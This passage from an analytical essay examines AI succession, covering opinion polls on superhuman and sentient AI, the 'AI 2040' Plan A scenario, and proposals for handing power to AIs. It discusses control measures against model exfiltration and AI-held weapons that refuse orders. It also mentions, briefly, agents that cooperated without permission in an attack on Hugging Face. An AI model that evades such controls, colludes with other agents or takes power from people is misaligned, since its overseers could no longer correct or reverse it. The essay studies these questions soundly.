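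Developers might try to avoid the problem by designing AIs that enjoy serving people. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think this could make matters worse, because if an AI had the moral status of a human, it would be wrong to build it to value its own life less than its owner's convenience. Similarly, raising a child to want nothing but housework would not make the child's servitude acceptable, even if the child were happy.

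A simpler way to keep humans dominant without wronging anyone is to build only AIs that do not matter morally. Carson's hope that AI will remain just a tool would then be harmless. But developers would need to know which designs to avoid, and theories of consciousness still differ on which those are. A company might also build morally significant AIs by accident, or because a rival had found that they worked better.

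Equal rights for AIs would also cause problems. If every AI had a vote, a company could make a million copies of one the day before an election. Even people who think species is morally irrelevant would need to limit such votes, because otherwise whoever owned the most chips would decide the election. A constitution might give humans and AIs separate legislative chambers and require both to agree, or let each group govern its own affairs. Either arrangement would protect human self-government without making humans dominant.

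The best argument for human dominance is that humans should rule for now, because a mistake could be fatal and nobody can yet tell which AIs are trustworthy. Colonial powers made the same kind of argument for their rule after the First World War. The League of Nations put several territories under its members' control on the grounds that the people living there were "not yet able to stand by themselves". The governments in charge had little reason to decide that these people were ready to govern themselves. South Africa took over what is now Namibia under this system in 1920 and did not leave until 1990. If people want temporary control over AIs to be more than an excuse, they will have to say in advance what evidence would end it, and let someone other than the AIs' owners judge whether that evidence exists.

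## Surveys: what the public and AI researchers say they want

If handing over humanity's future requires people's consent, it matters what they would agree to. Pollsters have mostly asked Americans whether companies should build very powerful or sentient AI, not whether AI should take humanity's place. The responses are still useful because few people who reject such systems are likely to want one as a successor.

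### The public on superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It first gave them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".

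The 64% combines two different views. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never to superhuman AI, while 34% would accept it once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Another 31% chose neither these answers nor the fastest option. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in an institute press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who chose the fastest option from 100%, which counts undecided people as opponents.

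It is also easy to agree that a technology should wait until it is safe. Even Daniel Faggella, who hopes for a worthy successor, thinks an unworthy one would be a disaster. The word "controllable" is more informative, because an AI that humans control has not succeeded them. But the question combined safety and control, so we can't tell how many respondents cared about control for its own sake and how many only wanted to avoid harm.

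Only 17% said developers should never build expert-level AI, while 30% said this about superhuman AI, so some people seem to object specifically to AI that surpasses humans. The reasons against developing advanced AI that respondents supported most were human extinction, people becoming enfeebled, and the concentration of power.

Other polls measure more general unease. Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI among US adults in March 2026, including worries about work, politics, the military and data centres. These worries are compatible with almost any view about who should run the world in the far future.

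### Respect for sentient AI, and a ban on making it

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern, asks about digital minds more directly. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks Americans how far they agree with statements about sentient AIs, meaning AIs that could have experiences such as happiness and suffering. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of one round in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 respondents in all. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 38% supported giving them legal rights. But 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

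If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% of them must have wanted both respect for sentient AIs and a ban on creating them. These views are consistent, just as someone can oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still want the existing ones to have good lives. Bradley and Saad's argument suggests a similar position, which is to avoid creating AIs that people could wrong.

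Support for a ban in a survey may not mean support for an actual law. In 2017 the Sentience Institute found that almost half of Americans agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses, although the great majority eat meat. People often agree with a statement that sounds kind or cautious without thinking about what they would have to give up. A better question about an AI ban would mention a drawback, such as slower medical research, and ask whether people still wanted the ban.

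In its supplementary survey of 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute found that only 23% trusted AI companies to put safety before profits. So even people who could imagine a worthy successor might not want these companies to choose it.

Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public similar questions in 2024. The median researcher thought there was a 25% chance that AIs with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public said 30%. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such AIs, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Both groups were divided over whether anyone should create these AIs.

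### Would extinction be uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would destroy everything humanity might still achieve.

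In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people think human extinction is uniquely bad. They asked 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Almost everyone ranked them in that order. Participants then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third thought extinction was uniquely bad, since they judged that the last 20% of deaths made more difference than the first 80%.

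Just under a quarter of people chose it. Other participants, whom the researchers assigned at random, read a changed version of the question:

- When the victims were zebras instead of humans, about 44% thought extinction was uniquely bad.
- When the catastrophe made people infertile but killed nobody, about 47% did.
- When the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, about half did.
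- When they said that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a future far better than today in every way, about 77% did.

The first two changes make it easier to think beyond individual deaths, and the third draws attention to what comes afterwards. Schubert and colleagues infer that a focus on the immediate suffering usually keeps people from seeing extinction as uniquely bad. The last result shows that the quality of the lost future also matters to people, as it does in MacAskill's and Ord's calculations.

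This leaves open whether people would accept a good future with AIs instead of humans, as successionists might hope. Nobody replaced humanity in these scenarios, so the participants may have minded losing either the happy lives or the human ones. An experiment could separate the two by adding a version in which humans die out and conscious, flourishing AIs carry on. If far fewer people then called extinction uniquely bad, that would suggest they mainly care about there being good lives, whereas little change would suggest they mainly care about humanity.

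The exact percentages may also depend on who takes part. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared AIMS answers from a nationally representative sample with those from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. The answers differed substantially, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex. Much research in moral psychology relies on websites like this. The differences between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy than any single percentage is as an estimate of public opinion.

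### The estimate that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept replacement

People who write about succession often say that 5 to 10% of people working in AI would accept humanity's replacement. A commenter on Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay used the figure, for example, although Alexander gives no percentage himself. The closest thing to a source is Andrew Critch's 2024 essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says he thinks more than 1% of AI developers feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals, and "maybe as high as 10%".

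Critch's estimate is an impression from talking to hundreds of colleagues. He did not choose them at random or, as far as his essay shows, ask them all the same question. If he had spoken to 300 people, his range would run from three people to 30, so counting a few jokes or remarks about the very distant future could change the estimate a great deal. People who hold the view might also have been unusually keen to discuss it with someone known for worrying about extinction, or unusually careful to hide it.

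He also defines successionism broadly. It includes people who would sacrifice humanity for a better kind of being, but also people who hate humanity, care only about their own tribe, or chase short-term goals and ignore the consequences. He compares successionism to, among other things, a tobacco executive's attitude to his customers. Many of the people in his estimate might therefore not think that AIs deserve the future.

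The number has since become more precise, though no new survey supports the change. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) credits Critch with two estimates: about 5% of AI professionals think humans should accept extinction because AIs will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AIs will be morally superior. His 2024 essay gives only the single range, so he may have given these figures elsewhere. The two groups could also overlap, so the figures can't simply be added to get 15%. *Suicidal Compassion* also argues that utilitarians inside AI companies are a threat to humanity, though it allows that perhaps none of its examples would endorse extinction. It infers their influence largely from their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but those links don't establish what anyone would choose.

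The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at leading AI companies off the record. She told 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, that several prominent people were indifferent to whether humans stay in charge or even preferred AIs. One of them worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show. But Sun does not think this is the majority view in the companies, or even a common one. Her interviews and the New York symposium on worthy successors show that some influential people hold this view, but not how many.

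### What researchers say when someone does survey them

A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. We can't infer from such a forecast whether a researcher would accept the outcome, since someone can think extinction is quite likely and work on AI to prevent it.

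Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024, which its organisers call the largest social science survey of AI researchers so far. A smaller survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closer to asking what researchers want. In that survey, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. The 23% figure doesn't measure support for succession, because many people want artificial general intelligence as a tool.

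Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median estimates were a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have subjective experience, a 65% chance that someone would build such a computer this century, and a 20% chance that someone would do so by 2030. Many expected digital minds' combined capacity for welfare to match that of billions of humans within a decade of the first one being created. They disagreed about whether these minds would be happy on the whole, and the moral case for replacing humans depends heavily on that. The respondents were chosen for their interest in the subject, so they probably take digital minds more seriously than most scientists do.

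### Where public speakers disagree

Researchers can also look for people's values in what they say in public, without a survey. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs.

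The speakers disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final and nobody can guarantee permanent control. Better evidence could in principle bring them closer together. But when guests discussed AI companions, they often disagreed about values, such as whether comfort from an artificial partner is worth as much as comfort from a person.

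This suggests that most public argument about extinction is not about succession. But guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise, and the language models had to infer them. A speaker who privately thought AI should replace humanity might never say so on a podcast. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they can analyse only the reasoning people express.

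### What people sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories besides the best-known ones, such as the political strategist Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,100 signatories when it launched in July 2026.

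Signing the 2025 statement is fairly good evidence that someone does not want an uncontrolled AI to take over soon, but much weaker evidence of their view of succession in general. One signatory may want humans to rule forever, another may want scientists to take more time over building a worthy successor, and a third may care mostly about jobs. All three can support slowing AI development while disagreeing about where it should lead.

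The second condition in the 2025 statement would allow superintelligence if the public wanted it, so the statement is not a promise of permanent human rule. We also can't infer from the signatures what share of researchers agree, because we don't know how many people read the statement and decided not to sign. Some who declined may share its aim but think a ban couldn't be enforced, or worry about their jobs.

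### Consent and moral truth

Public opinion has been badly wrong about who deserves equal treatment. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. The earlier majority's disapproval did not make such marriages wrong. Similarly, if 69% of people want to ban sentient AI, that does not show whether a particular AI can suffer or whether its life would be worth living.

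If a handover to digital successors requires people's consent, public opinion matters to whether it may go ahead. A poll showing opposition can therefore undermine a company's claim to be building a successor on humanity's behalf. But the polls on superhuman and sentient AI covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the people whose consent a global handover would need.

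## Scenarios: proposals for coexistence, handover and continued human rule

Most polls ask whether companies should build superhuman AI, not what kind of society should follow it. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes one such society year by year. Its six authors include the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, governments follow a course called Plan A and delay superintelligence until 2040.

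### What a scenario can show

Kokotajlo and his co-authors think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Even for a simple-sounding ban on dangerous training, for example, the writer has to decide who inspects the data centres and what happens when a company turns an inspector away. Larsen (2026), one of the six authors, adds in *Plan A* that a plan is more likely to contain unnoticed contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely.

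A scenario cannot show how likely its events are. If a plan needs six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plan has about a 26% chance of working. Detail can also make a story feel more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second group gave higher figures, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

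The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and predicts what would follow from adopting it. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not a listed author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices because the authors decided it would, while other countries pursue their own interests. The scenario therefore tests whether China might accept the deal but assumes that an American president would offer it. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a sympathetic response, places this future around the 95th to 99th percentile of how well events might turn out.

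### Plan A, year by year

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and pause the development of new models, while still using existing ones. Because the two governments have power over the few companies that can design or make advanced chips, they can direct new chips to licensed data centres that both sides inspect. The scenario's authors estimate that inspectors could also find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and the rest can be traced through sales records. Companies must make their AI research public.

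The authors calculate that a government secretly training AI on the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which sets a deadline. Alexander gives two more reasons to finish within a few decades: arms control agreements tend to break down, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on hardware too small to find.

In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate, and around the middle of the decade they hold it at the level of the most capable humans. By 2035, ITmedia reports, AIs do about 85% of all work and the economy roughly doubles every year. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the share of Americans in paid work at only 8% by the mid-2030s. About half of Americans have jobs today, so the two figures roughly agree. Everyone receives a "citizen's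 dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 in Alexander's account. ITmedia puts the 2035 payment at around $1 million.

During these years nobody has to trust the AIs completely. Guards search people who enter or leave the data centres, AIs from rival companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The slow connections could conflict with the promised abundance. If a model's file were 10 terabytes, an invented but plausible size, making a theft take 20 years would mean limiting outgoing data to an average of about 16 kilobytes a second, or roughly 2,600 words of text. A data centre running a million AI workers would produce far more, so its operators would have to keep most of the work inside or check outgoing text for hidden data.

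Meanwhile, billions of AIs work on alignment. If they solve it, governments ease the limits from 2040 and superintelligence follows. Alexander says the date is mainly a storytelling choice, and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

### What humans would still decide

Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. The American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions. If one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. In ITmedia's account, AIs also take control of the armed forces and infrastructure.

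Humans could therefore still pass laws, set taxes and replace their leaders, but they could not use the army against the AIs' judgement. Their influence over the more distant future is vaguer, since superintelligent AIs would plan it "in consultation with human governments", as Alexander puts it. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors wrote that by the epilogue people should mostly be handing the remaining philosophical problems to the AIs.

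Plan A ends in a handover, though Torres's summary overstates it by saying that people give up all power. It is a handover because an AI that guards a constitution also has to interpret it. Suppose voters elect a president who has promised to return the missiles to human officers. The AI could treat her order as ordinary policy or as the first step in a coup. If the AI's judgment on that is final, the AI also determines how much humans get to decide.

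### Economic and political objections

Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would cost some $540 trillion a year, more than 15 times current US economic output. Alexander explains that the amounts allow for extreme deflation and that the government ties the dividend to the production of computing power. People could then afford vast amounts of anything AIs can make, but not much more land.

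F-NEWS's *AI 2040* objects that the dividend works only if governments take the profits of technology companies and share them out. It expects job losses and greater concentration of capital to come first. The scenario's own dates add to this worry, because AIs replace most workers by 2035 but do not become trustworthy guardians of the constitution until about 2040. For around five years, people would be without the bargaining power that came from their work, and there would be no aligned AI to stop a government from cutting their income. The dividend would depend on elections and courts that had never been tested under these conditions.

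Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The plan gives China a selfish reason to sign, since China is behind in the race and would gain from a tie. Its explanation of why the United States would give up its lead is weaker. If both countries did sign, they would still need to keep their growth rates close. If their economies started equal and one grew 150% a year while the other grew 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years, and the smaller country might decide to cheat before then.

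Other countries have even less say. Alexander describes them as observers who don't really vote, and says that including them would be a nice gesture but not strictly necessary. The United States and China contain only about a fifth of the world's people. If a handover requires consent, Plan A as he describes it would have the consent of two governments, and China's does not hold free elections.

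Semafor also argues that today's AI could produce years of economic growth even if frontier development stopped now. If so, a slower plan would sacrifice less growth than its opponents fear, and there would be more time to seek wider agreement.

### The handover debate

In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), Alexander defended the idea of handing power to AIs. He calls it "handoverism" and distinguishes it from successionism, which he rejects as "very bad". A handoverist puts human interests first but thinks aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Alexander sees the state as a provider of services such as public order. People would let robots collect their rubbish if robots did it better, so he asks why they should treat lawmaking differently.

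Alexander describes five versions, from weakest to strongest. The first, "Kemalist AI", is the best argued. It responds to the danger that AI will replace the workers and soldiers who can now refuse a tyrant's orders. A president with sole command of the robot army could seize power, and so could a group of officials acting together if each order needed their approval. He would therefore make the robots loyal to democracy itself.

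The name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. In 1960 it overthrew an elected government, and the next year the new regime hanged the former prime minister, Adnan Menderes. The example shows that guardians of a constitution can come to see voters as its enemies. Alexander says that relying on AI soldiers would not be fundamentally different from relying on human ones, "just more final", but that finality is a large difference. Human soldiers argue, desert and retire, while a robot army running on copies of one model might make the same mistake everywhere at once.

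In the second version, voters can elect an AI as president. Alexander imagines a perfectly aligned "Claude 10" that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and shares the reader's politics more closely than any human candidate. The only obvious reason to vote against it is that voters could not confirm this description. In the third, the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains a personal AI on their political views. The AI studies the laws, negotiates with everyone else's AI and votes as its owner would with more time and knowledge. The owner can overrule it at any time.

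Parekh's *AI* (2026) lists the last two as "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They might ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, replies that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Even if they could, she thinks comfortable lives in a civilisation that people no longer direct would be closer to dystopia than utopia.

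Suppose an AI government passed exactly the laws its citizens would have passed themselves. On Alexander's view of the state, the citizens would have lost nothing, but Teslo would say they had lost their self-determination. Evidence about how well AIs govern cannot settle this disagreement, though it could settle a narrower one, because Alexander's case also rests on his belief that human politics is getting worse and may end in dictatorship or civil war.

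According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of people in AI safety outside the big companies hold some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay, so her estimate is an impression rather than a survey result. Some of the people she describes are resigned to a handover but don't want one. A person who builds AI at one of the companies told her that a handover was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

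Parekh expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, with no single AI in charge. That would remove the danger of a mistake by a single ruler. But hundreds of agents cooperated without permission in the attack on Hugging Face, so having many AIs does not guarantee that people stay in control.

### Taking power back

In March 2026 Kokotajlo distinguished a "decision handoff", in which AIs make choices without a human, from a "trust handoff", in which AIs gain the ability to harm people and people must rely on them not to use it. A company that lets AIs set prices but can switch them off in an afternoon has handed over decisions but very little trust. In Plan A, AIs do most of the world's work in 2035 on similar terms, and people hand over trust only around 2040.

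People can reverse a decision handoff as long as they still know how to do the work, but to reverse a trust handoff they also need the AIs to cooperate. Alexander's ordering of handoffs from weakest to strongest is therefore a misleading guide to risk. An AI president who serves four years and can lose an election may be easier to remove than robot soldiers that never make policy but hold all the weapons.

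If the soldiers were designed to stand down on command, a usurper could give the command, but if nobody could give it, the handover would be permanent. A possible compromise is to make them stand down only after two referendums, held several years apart, each pass by a large majority. Alexander doubts that voters could approve every military order with personal digital keys, but approving one recall would be far easier. The AIs would still have to be honest about the count and not manipulate the campaign.

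Some people who expect a handover think it could be temporary. Aligned AIs might be better than governments at negotiating a slowdown, and could return decisions to humans once the danger had passed. A temporary handover would be a strong reason to keep parliaments and ministries open in the meantime.

Keeping them open might not be enough, because officials who only reviewed an AI's proposals could lose their skills in the way Vallor describes. If careers last 40 years and officials' ages are evenly spread, half of those who had done the job without AI would retire within 20 years. Even if medicine let them work longer, they would still fall out of practice. Good AI advice would also make the loss hard to notice.

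Britain offers a mild example of lost skill. It left trade negotiations to European institutions from 1973, and when it voted in 2016 to leave the European Union it had few experienced negotiators of its own. It rebuilt the skill partly by recruiting abroad, including a chief trade negotiation adviser from New Zealand. After a worldwide handover, there might be no country with experienced people to recruit. Spain held free elections in 1977 after four decades without them, so people can recover self-government after a long gap. But Spaniards had staffed the ministries, courts and factories throughout the dictatorship. To keep a handover reversible, governments would probably have to reserve some difficult work for humans even when AIs did it better, and voters would have to accept the worse results.

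### Tools, reflection and separate territories

Mustafa Suleyman, as chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wants systems that surpass people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, but have limited autonomy and always serve humans. He has also argued that developers should avoid building AIs that seem conscious. His proposal comes closest of these to permanent human rule, and it would not require solving alignment for an all-powerful mind.

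Restricting AI to narrow systems would work only if competitors accepted the same limits, since a general and autonomous system might earn more than a narrow one. The restriction also does not settle which humans are in charge. Nielsen's warning about obedient AI in a dictator's hands applies to narrow systems too, and Alexander's robot soldiers are supposed to prevent that danger.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a "Long Reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, working out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. *Pause at least after unipolarity* recommends a similar delay, which might also last centuries, once a country or coalition has something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. Its author hopes other countries would remain sovereign except in military matters and in building more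 powerful AI.

Plan A allows much less time because it expects the agreement between rivals to be fragile. An agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about an 82% chance of lasting a decade but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. A single dominant power could make the risk much smaller. But in his 2021 objection to the Long Reflection, Robin Hanson argued that a world government strong enough to prevent irreversible change might never give up control. People would also need to keep arguing freely under that government to learn anything from the extra centuries.

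Humans and AIs could instead divide resources between them. In the simplest version, humans keep the Earth and AIs settle other stars, so neither rules the other. The division would have to come early. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company that seized the solar system's unowned resources could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority, with perhaps a billion times more energy.

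Humans would also have to divide their own share among themselves. The epilogue to *AI 2040* includes auctions for galaxies, and *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that today's distribution of wealth would become permanent ownership of the cosmos. Some people would buy other people's galaxies, leaving an underclass that was rich by the standards of 2026 but could never catch up. A rule against selling one's whole share would prevent part of this, but it would also restrict what people may do with their property.

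Any division needs enforcement, since AIs with the resources of many stars could break a promise to Earth whenever they liked. News of an invasion in the Andromeda galaxy would take 2.5 million years to arrive, too late for anyone to help. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore considers sending a superintelligent guard with every group of settlers. "Nightwatchman" is Robert Nozick's word for a state that only protects people and property. The guards might preserve a great variety of societies, but whoever wrote their instructions would decide for everyone what counted as aggression, and later generations might be unable to change that definition.

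The proposals differ most in whether people could change their minds:

| Proposal | Who decides | What protects humans | What AIs receive | Can people undo it? | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A after 2040 | Humans on policy, AIs on the use of force | The AIs' values | Command of weapons | Only if the AIs agree | A lasting US–China deal and solved alignment |
| Robot soldiers loyal to democracy | Elected humans | Soldiers that refuse to join a coup | Military power without a say in policy | Only if the soldiers accept the order | Developers can define loyalty to democracy and instil it |
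| AI president | The AI, within the constitution | Elections and courts | Public office | Yes, if someone else controls the army | Voters can tell what the AI is really like |
| Personal AI delegates | AIs voting for their owners | Each owner's right to overrule | A vote on someone else's behalf | Yes, if people still follow politics | Delegates represent their owners faithfully |
| Godlike AI | The AI | The AI's values | Control of everything | Only if the AI agrees | People can verify near-perfect alignment |
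| Humanist superintelligence | Humans | Limits on what each system can do | Nothing of their own | Yes | Rivals accept the limits and no owner abuses the tools |
| Long reflection | Humans, under a ban on irreversible steps | Enforcement of the ban | Nothing permanent until it ends | Yes, if the enforcer gives up power | People use the time to learn |
| Separate territories | Humans on Earth, AIs elsewhere | A guarded boundary | Most of space | Probably not once AIs have settled | A guard that neither side can defeat or corrupt |
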